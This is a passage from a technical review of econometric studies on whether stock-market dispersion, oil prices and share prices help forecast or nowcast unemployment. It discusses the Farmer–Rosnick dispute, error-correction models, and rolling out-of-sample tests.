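In twelve other advanced economies, eleven of them European, an unexpected rise in dispersion raised unemployment by at most about 0.3 points, and the effect took six years to peak. The signal also came early in the American housing bust. Homebuilders' shares began to do worse than the market in late 2005 and were trailing it by more than 10 percent a quarter by early 2006, but the average length of unemployment among construction workers did not begin to rise until early 2008. Someone who raised a nowcast in 2006 because of homebuilders' shares would have correctly predicted the industry's downturn but mispredicted the next unemployment release for about two years.

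Eiling, Kan and Sharifkhani (2021), in *Sectoral Labor Reallocation and Return Predictability*, provide the evidence closest to a nowcast. They mainly study whether dispersion in returns across industries predicts share returns, and they use unemployment to check that dispersion measures what they think it does. To calculate dispersion, they took monthly returns on 49 US industries from January 1952 to December 2019, removed the effect of the market as Brainard and Cutler had done, and measured how much the industries' returns over the past twelve months differed from one another.

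In data up to April 2003, industry share returns were related to later hiring. Among 35 industries ranked by their returns over the past year, employment grew by 1.5 percentage points more over the following year in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth. When dispersion was in its highest tenth, the bottom fifth cut employment by almost 2 percent over the next year, while growth in the top fifth was no longer distinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that growing industries have trouble absorbing workers from shrinking ones.

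They then used dispersion to predict changes in economy-wide unemployment. The table gives the percentage of the variation in those changes that dispersion explained.

| Months ahead | All unemployed | Unemployed 27 weeks or more | Unemployed 5 weeks or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.51 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 3.11 | 4.12 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 4.50 | 5.25 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 3.25 | 4.92 | 0.13 |

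The one-month result is still a forecast, because it uses returns up to the end of one month to predict the change in unemployment between that month and the next. It is statistically significant but very small. It explains 0.89 percent of the variation, which reduces the typical error by less than half a percent. When the unemployment rate is 4.0 percent, dispersion one standard deviation above its average implies a rate about 0.013 points higher a month later, a tenth of the sampling noise in the monthly change. The implied rate two years later is about 0.24 points higher, which is close to the effect in Chen and colleagues' equations and could matter to a central bank.

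Even these figures may overstate how much dispersion helps forecasters, because the equation omits past changes in unemployment. If dispersion is high in recessions that have already begun, some of its apparent predictive power comes from information already in the last few unemployment releases.

### Oil and the interest rate

The best-known work on commodity prices is the study by Carruth and colleagues, who argued that expensive oil forces wages down and unemployment up. They fitted their equations to quarterly US data from the second quarter of 1954 to the second quarter of 1995. The model has two parts, a long-run relation between the levels of the variables and a short-run equation for how unemployment moves back towards it. Economists call this an error-correction model. Hooker (1999), in *Oil and the Macroeconomy Revisited*, gives the coefficients for a version of it (he was one of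 the three authors of the original). The long-run part is

$$u_t = 2.876 + 0.054\,o_t + 0.047\,r_t + e_t,$$

where $o$ is the real oil price as an index with 1982 at about 100, $r$ is the real interest rate on five-year government bonds and $e$ is the gap between actual unemployment and the level that the equation implies. The short-run part is

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta u_t = {} & 0.009 + 0.405\,\Delta u_{t-1} + 0.131\,\Delta u_{t-2} \\ & + 0.001\,\Delta o_{t-1} - 0.012\,\Delta o_{t-2} + 0.017\,\Delta o_{t-3} \\ & - 0.026\,\Delta r_{t-1} - 0.014\,\Delta r_{t-2} - 0.140\,e_{t-1},\end{aligned}$$

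where $\Delta$ means the change from the previous quarter.

Suppose the oil index rises by a third, from 60 to 80, and stays there. The long-run equation implies that unemployment will eventually be 1.08 points higher. In the first quarter, the last term closes 14 percent of this 1.08-point gap, which adds 0.15 points, and the first oil term adds another 0.02, for a rise of about 0.17 points, or 0.06 points a month. Repeating the calculation gives a total rise of 0.6 points after three quarters and 0.9 after four. The rise is fastest in the third quarter, at about 0.48 points, or 0.16 points a month.

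The equation explains 29 percent of the variation in quarterly changes, and its typical error is 0.37 points. Oil may not account for most of this explained variation, since the strongest term is the previous quarter's change in unemployment. The oil price matters a great deal in the long-run equation, where the interest rate is not statistically significant.

In the first of two tests on withheld data, Carruth and colleagues estimated the model on data from 1954 to 1978 and used it to predict unemployment until 1995, given actual oil prices and interest rates. One version also used actual unemployment to calculate how far unemployment was from its long-run level. Its predictions stayed close to the real path because actual unemployment kept correcting them. The stricter version used the model's own earlier predictions instead. It got the broad path right, but predicted too much unemployment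 in the early 1980s and too little in 1992 and 1993. The test is good evidence that oil and unemployment remained related after 1978, but not that anyone could have forecast unemployment in 1979, because the predictions required oil prices from the next sixteen years.

In the second test, they estimated the model on data up to the end of 1990 and forecast unemployment for the eight quarters of 1991 and 1992, holding the oil price and the interest rate at their 1990 averages. The root mean squared error was 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the Blue Chip consensus of about forty professional forecasts and 0.92 for the forecasting firm DRI. The professionals expected unemployment to rise by 0.2 or 0.3 points in 1991 and then fall back, while the model predicted a rise of nearly two points in 1991 and a rate above 7 percent in 1992. The actual rate rose more slowly in 1991 and then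 sharply in 1992.

This is an impressive result, but it comes from one forecast made on one date. Carruth and colleagues chose the period partly because oil prices had jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait, which suits a model based on oil. The oil price directly accounted for most of the predicted rise only in the first two quarters of 1991. After that, the predicted rise came almost entirely from unemployment's own momentum and its slow return to the long-run level. A univariate model would have captured some of that momentum, but they did not compare theirs with one.

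Hooker repeated the exercise for 1991 to 1998 with the version printed above, estimated on data up to the end of 1990. This time he used actual oil prices, but the model captured only a modest part of the rise in unemployment during the recession of 1990–91. It did better on the long fall that followed, while oil prices were falling. The RMSE for the eight years was 0.86 percentage points. The earlier success in 1991 and 1992 therefore depended partly on the exact form of the equation.

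### What happened after 1980

Hamilton (1983) found that oil prices Granger-caused US output and unemployment. Hooker shows that this relation no longer held once the sample included the 1980s. In his standard equation for output, oil prices were significant in every sample that ended before 1983. In samples ending in the late 1980s or the 1990s, chance alone would typically produce a relation at least as strong more than half the time. He reports similar results for unemployment.

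Whether oil prices have predicted unemployment since 1980 depends on which other variables are in the equation. Hooker ran nine tests on samples that began in 1979, 1980 or 1981 and ended in 1998, using four, six or eight quarters of past values. When the equation contained only unemployment and the real oil price, the oil price was significant at the 5 percent level in seven of the nine tests. The two exceptions used samples beginning in 1981, which leave out the large price rises of 1979 and 1980. When he added the three-month Treasury bill rate, import price inflation and general inflation, the oil price was not significant in any of the tests.

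Carruth and colleagues had already noticed that adding short-term interest rates weakens the result for oil. One explanation is that oil prices never affected unemployment and only appeared to because they moved with monetary policy. They reject this because oil prices predicted unemployment before 1980 even in equations that included short-term interest rates. Hooker prefers the explanation that since about 1980 the Federal Reserve has responded to higher oil prices by raising interest rates, which raises unemployment. Oil prices would then still affect unemployment, but adding them would do little to improve a forecast that already uses interest rates and inflation.

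Other economists tried to restore the relation by measuring oil prices differently. They argued that only price increases matter, particularly those that follow a calm period or take the price above its high for the previous year. Hooker tested two such measures. The first, which gives extra weight to increases after calm periods, predicted output extremely well until he removed a single quarter, the first of 1957. Oil had risen by only about 10 percent in that quarter, but prices had been so stable that the measure recorded the rise as its largest shock since the war, and a deep recession began that August. Without that quarter, neither measure was reliably significant. In forecasts of unemployment for 1991 to 1998, again using actual oil prices, they had RMSEs of 1.29 and 1.17 points. Both predicted that unemployment would return to around 7 percent by late 1997, but it was falling steadily.

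### The years of fixed oil prices before 1973

Andreopoulos (2006), in *The Real Interest Rate, the Real Oil Price, and US Unemployment Revisited*, points out that the dollar price of oil was virtually fixed from 1954 to 1973, apart from a few small adjustments. The real price changed mostly because inflation eroded it. In data that Carruth, Hooker and Oswald (2000) published in *Updated Real Oil Price and US Unemployment Figure and Data*, the real oil price index stayed between 0.429 and 0.433 from the start of 1954 to the third quarter of 1955, while unemployment rose from 5.2 to 6.0 percent and then fell to 4.2 percent.

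Almost half the original sample therefore provides very little information about oil. Andreopoulos suspected that the model had attributed movements in unemployment during those years to the interest rate because it was the variable that moved. He re-estimated the long-run relation on data from 1970 to 2005. The interest rate was no longer significant, but oil still was, which weakens the two-price model and strengthens the case for oil. In an equation with oil alone, a doubling of the real oil price was associated with unemployment about 1.35 percentage points higher in the long run.

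The evidence from other countries is mixed. *Unemployment, oil prices and the real interest rate* (Carruth, Hooker and Oswald, 1994) reports some support for the same model in Canada and the United Kingdom, where the oil price again seemed especially important. Andreopoulos reports that in the euro area from 1970 to 2005, the interest rate was significant but energy prices were not.

He also tested whether oil's ability to predict US unemployment was steady over time, repeating the Granger test on a moving window of seven years. Oil passed in only six episodes in 45 years:

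- late 1965 to mid-1969
- late 1974 to mid-1978
- the first quarter of 1988
- late 1990 to mid-1992
- late 1994 to early 1995
- late 1995 to early 1997

These add up to 48 quarters, about a quarter of the time, whereas chance would produce about a tenth at the threshold he used. A relation therefore probably exists, but it is hard to rely on. Oil failed the test around the second oil shock of 1979–80 and in the recession of 1981–82, when unemployment reached its highest level between the Second World War and 2005. The first episode in which oil passed is also suspect, because it falls in years when the oil price was almost fixed and the real price mainly tracked inflation.

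*Oil Matters* (Andreopoulos 2009), the published version of this research, used a model in which the relation can hold in some periods and not in others, and concluded that oil prices help to forecast unemployment in recessions. Fromentin's finding for share prices is similar. Both are hard to use in practice because forecasters usually learn that a recession has begun only some months later.

These commodity studies all use crude oil, not copper, gold or a broad commodity index. Their coefficients cannot be applied to other commodities, whose prices may relate to unemployment differently. A high oil price raises costs for most firms, but a high copper price often means that builders and manufacturers are busy, so one might expect unemployment to fall when the copper price rises. Investors tend to buy gold when they are nervous, which suggests another relation.

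### From a fitted relation to next month's figure

A strong historical relation can still be useless for the next release. The real oil price had a correlation of 0.72 with unemployment four quarters later, so it accounted for about half of the variation in the unemployment rate. If the rate typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 points, a forecaster who knew only the oil price would still miss by

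$$1.5 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.72^2} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}.$$

By comparison, the no-change benchmark never missed by more than 0.2 points in the year to November 2026.

The historical studies give some reason to expect unemployment to drift upwards over the next few quarters, usually by a small amount, when industries' share returns have diverged for a year or oil has become much more expensive. Dispersion in returns one standard deviation above its average adds only about 0.01 percentage points a month. In Hooker's equation, a one-third rise in the oil price adds far more, up to about 0.16 points a month, but that peak comes only in the third quarter, and most of it comes from a single coefficient, the 0.017 on the change in the oil price three quarters earlier. The drift matters for forecasts a year or two ahead because it accumulates.

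The estimates also poorly match the data a nowcaster would use. Hooker used only the middle month of each quarter for both oil and unemployment, as did Carruth and colleagues. Eiling and colleagues used returns over a whole year, so one more week of trading barely changes their measure. None of these equations includes jobless claims or the consensus forecast, and none gives a separate weight to prices from the weeks between the reference week and the release. A forecaster would have to estimate a new equation to learn what a 5 percent fall in share prices during those weeks meant for the coming figure.

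## Share prices tested on later decades: Farmer and Rosnick

Farmer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed that the S&P 500 has a stable link to US unemployment. He tested this by estimating the link on data up to 1979 and forecasting the next three decades. David Rosnick of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington then examined the test using Farmer's data. Both used quarterly averages and forecast one quarter to three years ahead, so neither tried to estimate the next monthly release.

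### The model of 1953 to 1979

Farmer (2011), in *The Stock Market Crash of 2008 Caused the Great Recession*, which a journal published in 2012, transformed both series before relating them. He divided the S&P 500 by the average money wage, which removes inflation and general growth in pay, and took the logarithm:

$$p_t = \log\left(\frac{\text{S\&P 500}_t}{\text{money wage}_t}\right), \qquad u_t = \log\left(\frac{100\,U_t}{100 - U_t}\right),$$

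where $U$ is the unemployment rate in percent. The second fraction is the number of unemployed people for every hundred employed. At an unemployment rate of 4.5 percent it is 4.71, and its logarithm is 1.55.

Farmer wanted to treat unemployment as a series that can drift without limit, but a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so he used the transformed rate $u$, which can take any value. The transformation also makes effects roughly proportional to the unemployment rate. A rise of 0.1 in $u$ takes unemployment from 4.5 to 4.95 percent, or from 9 to 9.85 percent.

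His equation for unemployment, with a sign corrected as explained below, was

$$\Delta u_t = 0.0035 + 0.60\,\Delta u_{t-1} - 0.27\,\Delta p_{t-1} - 0.10\,(u_{t-1} + 0.62\,p_{t-1} - 7.4).$$

The first coefficient after the constant means that 60 percent of last quarter's change in unemployment tends to repeat. The next one means that unemployment rises after share prices fall. The bracket is the long-run link between the two, as in the error-correction model that Carruth and colleagues fitted to oil. Each quarter, unemployment closes a tenth of the gap between its current level and the level that goes with current share prices.

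The long-run link had the wrong sign in the printed paper, so higher share prices went with higher unemployment. With the index at 12,000 in wage units, roughly its level in early 2009, the printed version implies an unemployment rate of almost 100 percent, while the corrected one implies about 4.6 percent. The error was evidently a misprint, because Rosnick reproduced the results exactly from the data. Farmer acknowledged it in a footnote to his later reply.

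Farmer estimated the equation on the 107 quarters from the start of 1953 to the third quarter of 1979. He split the data there because many economic relations changed around the time Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve. He plotted the equation's forecasts for the next 126 quarters, up to early 2011, against actual unemployment. The two lines stayed close, and he concluded that the equation did "a remarkably good job".

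### Restarting the forecast every quarter

Rosnick replied in a blog post published by CEPR (2013) that almost any equation would have produced a similar picture. Farmer forecast only one quarter ahead each time, starting from the true unemployment rate of the quarter before, so an error in one forecast did not carry over into the next.

Suppose unemployment rises from 5 to 9 percent over eight quarters, by half a point each time, and a useless model predicts a fall of 0.1 points every quarter. If the model restarts each quarter from the previous quarter's actual rate, its last forecast is 8.4 percent, only 0.6 points too low, and on a chart covering thirty years its line would stay close to the actual one. If it runs from the start without corrections, its last forecast is 4.2 percent, which is 4.8 points too low.

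Restarting from the last known figure is reasonable, because a forecaster has that figure and should use it. But the forecasts then need to beat a benchmark that uses the same information, and Farmer had not compared his with one. Rosnick removed the share index from the model, leaving an equation that predicts each change in unemployment from the previous change alone. This univariate model forecast the years after 1979 much better than Farmer's, which was also biased towards predicting too little unemployment.

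Rosnick then ran the model forward from the fourth quarter of 2007 without later data. It predicted that unemployment would fall and settle at 3.2 percent by 2010, which would have been the lowest rate since 1953. The actual rate reached 10 percent.

Most of the crash in share prices came after that forecast date, so it is a little unfair to blame the model for missing it. Rosnick therefore fed in the part of each quarter's share-price movement that the model had not predicted. The model's unemployment rate then fell to 4.3 percent in late 2008 and peaked at only 5.2 percent, in the third quarter of 2009. By the model's estimate, the unpredicted movements in share prices had raised unemployment by less than two points.

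The long-run link explains why the predictions were so low. Farmer puts the index at about 24,000 wage units in the second quarter of 2007 and about 12,000 in the first quarter of 2009. The link implies unemployment of about 3 percent at the higher value and about 4.6 percent at the lower one. At the end of 2007, actual unemployment was close to 5 percent, far above the rate the link implied, so the model predicted a fall. Even after share prices halved, the implied rate was far below 10 percent.

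Much of the argument was about policy, because Farmer wanted the government to support share prices to reduce unemployment. Rosnick calculated that, under Farmer's model, holding unemployment at 4.8 percent would have required an S&P 500 above 3,250 by late 2010. That is more than 59 times company earnings averaged over the business cycle, compared with a peak of about 44 times in the boom of 2000.

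### Three models compared

Farmer first replied in 2013, and a journal published the final version in 2015. He accepted that the univariate model forecast better than his original one, but he argued that he had used the share prices in the wrong way. He added a third model, called the changes model here, which drops the long-run link and keeps only the recent changes in both series:

$$\Delta u_t = 0.49\,\Delta u_{t-1} - 0.36\,\Delta p_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta p_t = 0.13\,\Delta u_{t-1} + 0.40\,\Delta p_{t-1}.$$

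The equation for share prices lets the model forecast more than one quarter ahead. The univariate model is $\Delta u_t = 0.6\,\Delta u_{t-1}$. Farmer estimated all three on data up to the third quarter of 1979 and compared their errors from then until early 2011, for forecasts one to twelve quarters ahead. He plots the results but doesn't print the numbers, so the ranges below are approximate readings of his charts.

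| Model | What it uses | MSE relative to the univariate model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run link | Changes in both series and the link between their levels | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| Univariate | Past changes in unemployment | 1 |
| Changes | Past changes in both series | 0.78 to 0.98 |

At every horizon, the univariate model was more accurate than the long-run-link model but less accurate than the changes model. The changes model's ratio of 0.78 to 0.98 means that its typical error was about 1 to 12 percent smaller than the univariate model's. Its errors also centred on zero, while the univariate model's did not.

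Farmer anticipated the objection that such a gain is small, and answered it with forecasts made at three dates around the Great Recession. In the fourth quarter of 2007, adding share prices made little or no difference because they had not yet collapsed. A year later, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed, the changes model correctly predicted the size of the rise in unemployment four quarters ahead but overestimated the rise after that. The univariate model underestimated it by two percentage points. In the fourth quarter of 2009, after share prices had partly recovered, the changes model correctly predicted that the labour market would improve, while the univariate model predicted further deterioration.

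These forecasts are the best evidence in the exchange for using share prices. A univariate model can only extend the recent trend in unemployment, so it lags at every turning point. In late 2008, the fall in share prices showed that unemployment was about to rise much faster.

### Why the long-run link failed

Farmer attributes the failure of his first model to a structural break, a change in the long-run link between share prices and unemployment. When he estimated the link separately on the years after 1979, the coefficient on share prices fell from about 0.6 to 0.36 and the constant from 7.4 to 5.3. With the index at 24,000 wage units, the later link implies unemployment of about 5 percent, compared with about 3 percent under the earlier one. A model trained on the early data therefore kept pulling its forecasts towards a level that no longer applied, whereas the changes model does not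 pull its forecasts towards any long-run level.

Econometricians had described this problem well before the dispute. In the blog post *The Stock Market Crash*, the econometrician Giles (2013) agreed with Farmer that such breaks can badly damage an error-correction model's forecasts, and that the poor forecasts are no reason to ignore the long-run relation when setting policy.

The break was already visible in Farmer's original paper. He showed that the coefficients of a simple equation for unemployment, given in the table, hardly differed between the two periods, and concluded that the relation was stable.

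| Coefficient in the unemployment equation | 1953–1979 | 1979–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices, one quarter earlier | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Share prices, two quarters earlier | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Unemployment, one quarter earlier | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| Unemployment, two quarters earlier | −0.60 | −0.62 |

The individual coefficients do look alike in the two periods, but the long-run effect is a third smaller in the later one because it depends on small differences between them. The share-price coefficients add up to −0.06 before 1979 and −0.02 after it, and the unemployment coefficients add up to 0.90 and 0.95. Dividing the share-price sum by 1 minus the unemployment sum gives a long-run effect of 0.6 in size before 1979 and 0.4 after it, close to the estimates that Farmer published later.

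A break in 1979 is less certain. The two estimates of the link are within two standard errors of each other, and Farmer relies partly on the bad forecasts as evidence that the difference is real. In a second post, published by CEPR (2014), Rosnick tried to date the break by estimating the link over a moving 25-year window. The estimate drifted somewhat in the early 1990s, but the large change came only when data from after 2008 entered the window. Farmer's chart shows the two links diverging from 1985.

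The date of the break matters for judging the changes model. Rosnick asked why, if the economy had changed in 1979, Farmer still trained the new model on data from before 1980. Farmer answers that only the long-run link broke, while the response of unemployment to recent changes stayed the same, and the table partly supports this. But if the relation changed in 2008, the late-2008 forecast succeeded in the quarters for which the old data were least relevant. Rosnick thought the success was more likely a fluke than the result of new information.

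Rosnick also argued that the forecast should have been too high, because it assumed no further surprises in share prices, which then recovered strongly in 2009 and 2010. If share prices matter as much as the model implies, that recovery should have brought unemployment well below the forecast. The changes model's forecast was too high from the fifth quarter on, which fits his argument. If he is right, though, its accuracy over the first four quarters was partly luck.

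### What a 10 percent fall in share prices implies

Suppose the unemployment rate has been steady at 4.5 percent, and the quarterly average of the S&P 500 falls by 10 percent relative to wages, a fall of 0.105 in logarithms. The changes model multiplies this by 0.36, so $u$ rises by 0.038 in the next quarter, from 1.550 to 1.588. That is 4.89 unemployed people for every hundred employed, or an unemployment rate of 4.67 percent. The rate rises by about 0.17 percentage points, or 0.16 if the fall in logarithms is rounded to 0.10.

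The effect builds up, because unemployment has momentum and the model also expects share prices to fall further after a fall.

| Quarters after the fall | Predicted unemployment rate (%) | Rise since the previous quarter (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4.82 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 4.91 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.96 | 0.05 |

A rise of nearly half a point within a year would matter to a central bank, but the effect on the next monthly release is tiny. Spread over three months, 0.17 points is about 0.06 points a month, less than the rounding step of 0.1 and less than half of the sampling noise. Xiao, Chen and Guerard (2022), in *Forecasting the US Unemployment Rate*, fitted a univariate model to monthly US data from 1959 to 2019 and found an error variance of 0.026, or a typical one-month error of 0.16 points. A 10 percent fall in share prices therefore changes the forecast for a whole quarter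 by about as much as this model's typical error for a single month.

The timing of the fall also matters, because the model uses quarterly averages. If the index drops 10 percent in the last week of a quarter, the average for that quarter hardly changes, and most of the predicted effect arrives a quarter later. Likewise, the average for the first quarter of 2020 reflected only part of the crash that began in late February.

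In *Don't Panic --- Yet!*, a blog post written during a sharp fall in the market, Farmer (2014) gave a rule of thumb that a lasting 10 percent fall leads to a "3% increase" in the unemployment rate. He meant 3 percent of the rate, not 3 percentage points, so a rate of 4.5 percent would rise by about 0.14 points. This roughly matches the first row of the table. He added that the fall must last at least three months, and that a drop which reverses within a week has no effect on jobs. Having share prices daily is therefore of little use if one has to wait a quarter to find out whether a fall counts.

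A much larger number in his paper fails the same check. Farmer simulated a one-quarter shock of 30 percent to the S&P 500, after which the index halves and unemployment rises from 4.5 to 18 percent. He suggests that this would have happened in 2008 without the Federal Reserve's intervention. But the coefficients he lists for the simulation are 0.6 on the previous change in unemployment and −0.3 on the previous change in share prices. They imply that each 1 percent fall in share prices eventually raises the unemployment rate by 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75 percent of its level. Halving the index would then raise unemployment from 4.5 to about 7.6 percent.

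### Objections to the winning model

Farmer presented the changes model after he and Rosnick had both seen how unemployment and share prices moved up to 2011. He estimated its coefficients on data from before 1980, but he chose its form knowing that the long-run link had failed. The choice was not arbitrary, because the econometric literature had already recommended working with changes when a long-run relation may have broken. Even so, the years from 1979 to 2011 were no longer fully withheld data, and the only clean test would use data from after the first quarter of 2011.

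The model also changed between versions of the reply. In the 2013 version the coefficients were 0.6 and −0.3, and the late-2008 forecast was right for three quarters and too high from the fourth. For the published version Farmer used robust regression, which gives less weight to extreme observations. The coefficients became 0.49 and −0.36, and the forecast was right for four quarters. Neither set of coefficients is unreasonable, but how long the model's most impressive forecast stayed right depends on an estimation method chosen after the event.

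Much of the gain probably comes from one crisis. Suppose the univariate model typically misses by 1 point when forecasting four quarters ahead. Its squared errors over about 120 such forecasts would then total roughly 120. If share prices eliminated a 2-point miss in just four of those forecasts, the total would fall by 16, lowering the MSE by 13 percent. The full gain was between 2 and 22 percent. Farmer does not report the comparison without 2008 and 2009, which would show how much of the gain came from the crisis. Fromentin's finding that share prices help mainly around crashes suggests that the gain in ordinary quarters was small.

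Fritsche and Pierdzioch (2016), in *Animal Spirits, the Stock Market, and the Unemployment Rate*, applied Farmer's transformation to quarterly German data from 1960 to 2014 and found that share prices Granger-caused unemployment. Unexpected movements in share prices accounted for about 8 percent of the variance of unemployment forecast errors one year ahead, 19 percent two years ahead and 57 percent ten years ahead. The relation seems to exist outside the United States, but it is weakest at the short horizons that matter for a nowcast. Fritsche and Pierdzioch did not forecast withheld data.

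Share prices may also be a proxy for another market price, the corporate bond spread. The spread is the extra interest that companies with a BAA credit rating, the lowest grade still considered relatively safe, pay over the government's ten-year rate. It widens when investors worry about bankruptcies. Farmer repeated his Granger tests with several other variables added. Output, investment, the Treasury bill rate and inflation did not change the result for share prices, but the spread did.

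The changes model's share-price coefficient was estimated on data from 1953 to 1979. In that period, share prices added nothing significant once the spread was in the equation (the p-value was 0.40), although they helped to predict the spread. Between 1979 and 2011, both the spread and share prices were highly significant. Farmer did not test a forecasting model containing the spread on the later decades, so his comparison does not show whether a forecaster should watch share prices, corporate bonds or both.

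## Attempts to estimate the next figure from monthly and daily prices

A few studies make estimates closer to the release than Farmer and Rosnick did. They use data available before the official figure to estimate the rate for the current month, the next month or the current quarter. None isolates the effect of a share or commodity price and shows that it makes real-time estimates of the monthly rate more accurate than a univariate model's. Some did not make this comparison, and in the closest tests, prices barely improved the estimates or made them worse.

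### Share prices and the Australian rate

The most direct attempt is the post at freerangestats.info on estimating Australia's unemployment rate for a month that has just ended, about two weeks before the official figure is published. The month's closing share prices are public by then, so this is a true nowcast.

The author fitted four models to monthly data from mid-2002 to 2019, because the share-price series began only in the early 2000s. All four are ARIMA models, which predict the next change in a series from its past changes and past forecast errors. The first used unemployment alone. The second added the interest rate, the third also added the month's growth in the ASX 200, Australia's main share index, and the fourth added the previous month's growth.

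The author first compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each coefficient:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of coefficients and $L$ is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. A new variable with one coefficient lowers the AIC only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 1.

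| Variables besides past unemployment | Coefficients | AIC | RMSE in the rolling test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −109.8 | 0.22 |
| Interest rate | 8 | −128.5 | 0.40 |
| Interest rate, share growth | 9 | −126.6 | not run |
| Interest rate, share growth in this month and the last | 10 | −124.8 | not run |

Adding the interest rate lowered the AIC by almost 19, which looks like strong evidence for including it. Adding share prices raised the AIC by 1.9, and adding the previous month's share prices raised it by another 1.8. By the AIC formula, these two additions raised $\ln L$ by about 0.06 and 0.10. A column of random numbers would raise $\ln L$ by 0.5 on average, so each share-price variable improved the fit less than random numbers usually would.

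The AIC measures fit on the same months used to estimate the model. In a long, stable sample, its penalty corrects for this, and it ranks models much as a test on unseen months would. The author doubted that the sample was long enough and ran a rolling test, re-estimating the model each month on all earlier months, forecasting the next month and recording the error. This reversed the ranking, with an RMSE of 0.22 points for the univariate model and 0.40 for the interest-rate model.

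The 0.40 probably exaggerates the difference. The average absolute errors are much closer, at 0.16 and 0.19 points. The gaps between the two models in RMSE, average absolute error and average error could all come from a single forecast, out of about 200, that was wrong by nearly five points. That forecast probably came early in the test, because the code sets no minimum training window and fits the first models to only a handful of months. Without it, the two models would be about equally accurate, so there would still be no reason to include the interest rate. On data since 1978, with share prices left out, the univariate model also had the better AIC, and the rolling test gave RMSEs of 0.24 and 0.33.

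The author dropped both share-price models because of their AIC and never ran the rolling test on them. This gap is fairly small, because the AIC had been lenient enough to accept a variable that did not help, and share prices still failed it. A bigger gap is that every model with share prices also included the interest rate. The author suspected that the interest rate had a good AIC because of the financial crisis, when the central bank cut rates as unemployment rose. Share prices fell in the same crisis, so they might have looked more useful without the interest rate in the model.

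The models also predict the unadjusted rate, while the headline figure is seasonally adjusted. The author planned to adjust the nowcast afterwards and checked how closely standard software reproduces the official adjustment. The software's result was off by 0.1 points or more in 13 of the months since 1978, which adds a small error that price data cannot remove.

### A leading index that contains share prices

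For the United States, the nearest equivalent is the rolling test by Xiao and colleagues, who forecast the unemployment rate one to twelve months ahead for every month from January 1990 to December 2019. Even the one-month forecast is not quite a nowcast, because it uses no data from the month being forecast, such as that month's jobless claims.

Share prices enter the forecasts through the Leading Economic Index, which the Conference Board, a business research group, compiles from ten series. These include factory hours, building permits, jobless claims, the gap between long and short interest rates, and an index of share prices. The Conference Board scales the series so that they vary equally, then weights them equally. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the one-month-ahead forecasts, in percentage points.

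| Model | 1990–2019 | 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| No-change benchmark | 0.153 | 0.200 |
| Univariate | 0.136 | 0.151 |
| Univariate plus jobless claims | 0.129 | 0.140 |
| The same plus the leading index | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| The same plus the interest-rate gap | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Random forest on all these inputs | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Average of five models | 0.128 | 0.130 |

Forecasts using jobless claims were significantly better than those of the univariate model. Adding the leading index to claims made the forecasts slightly worse over the thirty years, although the difference was not significant at one month. The index helped in two of the six five-year periods, 2005–09 and 2015–19, and hurt in the other four. Its gain in 2005–09 agrees with Farmer's result that share prices were most useful in late 2008, but share prices make up only a tenth of the index, so the gain may have come from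 another component.

Adding the index to the model with claims improved the fit but worsened the forecasts. The error variance over the whole sample fell from 0.021 to 0.020, but the mean squared error in the rolling test rose from 0.0167 to 0.0180. The index added six coefficients, and errors in estimating them increased the forecast error by more than the new information reduced it.

There was also little room for further improvement, because the model with claims had an RMSE of 0.129 points, about the same as the sampling noise in today's monthly change. In an earlier test, Thomakos and Guerard (2004) found that the RMSE was 7.6 percent lower than the no-change benchmark's with the leading index and 8.6 percent lower with claims. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

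Other studies also add share prices together with other variables. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) suits the question in one respect, since it uses data vintages and covers both the United States and the euro area. Its smallest model contains unemployment, inflation and a short-term interest rate. The medium one adds share prices, industrial production and a long-term interest rate, and the large one adds oil prices, exchange rates and other series. Because neither share prices nor oil prices are added alone, comparing the models' accuracy cannot show what either contributed.

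### Daily prices and a quarterly average

None of these models uses daily prices directly. A year has about 240 trading days, so a regression of quarterly unemployment on each of the past year's daily prices would need 241 coefficients, including the constant. That is more than the 200 quarters in fifty years of data. A mixed-frequency regression solves this problem by making the daily coefficients follow a smooth curve that one or two numbers can describe, and the researcher estimates those numbers instead of the 240 separate coefficients.

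Chuliá, Garrón and Uribe (2022), in *Monitoring daily unemployment at risk*, used this method to estimate the average US unemployment rate for a quarter before it ended. They started from the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed conducts every quarter, and tried to predict its error $e$ from one daily indicator. They made the curve quadratic and required it to flatten out at zero a year back. Only one quadratic shape satisfies both conditions, so the equation amounts to

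$$e = a + \theta \sum_{i=0}^{239}\left(1 - \frac{i}{240}\right)^2 x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the indicator's value $i$ trading days ago. Only $a$ and $\theta$ remain to be estimated. The weight on a price from 120 days ago is a quarter of the weight on today's, and the latest 60 trading days together carry about 58 percent of the total.

Chuliá and colleagues wanted a range of likely outcomes, so they estimated the equation four times, for the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the error. They then fitted a smooth probability distribution through the four results. They compared three market indicators with a daily index of real activity:

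- The volatility index measures how much options traders expect share prices to swing.
- The credit spread is the gap between interest rates on BAA-rated and AAA-rated corporate bonds.
- The interest-rate spread is the ten-year government bond rate minus the Federal Reserve's overnight rate.
- The Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index, which the Philadelphia Fed updates, combines official data such as jobless claims, payrolls and industrial production.

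The benchmark was the survey forecast with a spread based on its past errors. A model's score was the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual rate, minus the same logarithm for the benchmark. A positive score means the model did better than the benchmark. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.157 means the model typically gave the actual rate a density about 17 percent higher than the benchmark did, and −0.296 means about 26 percent lower.

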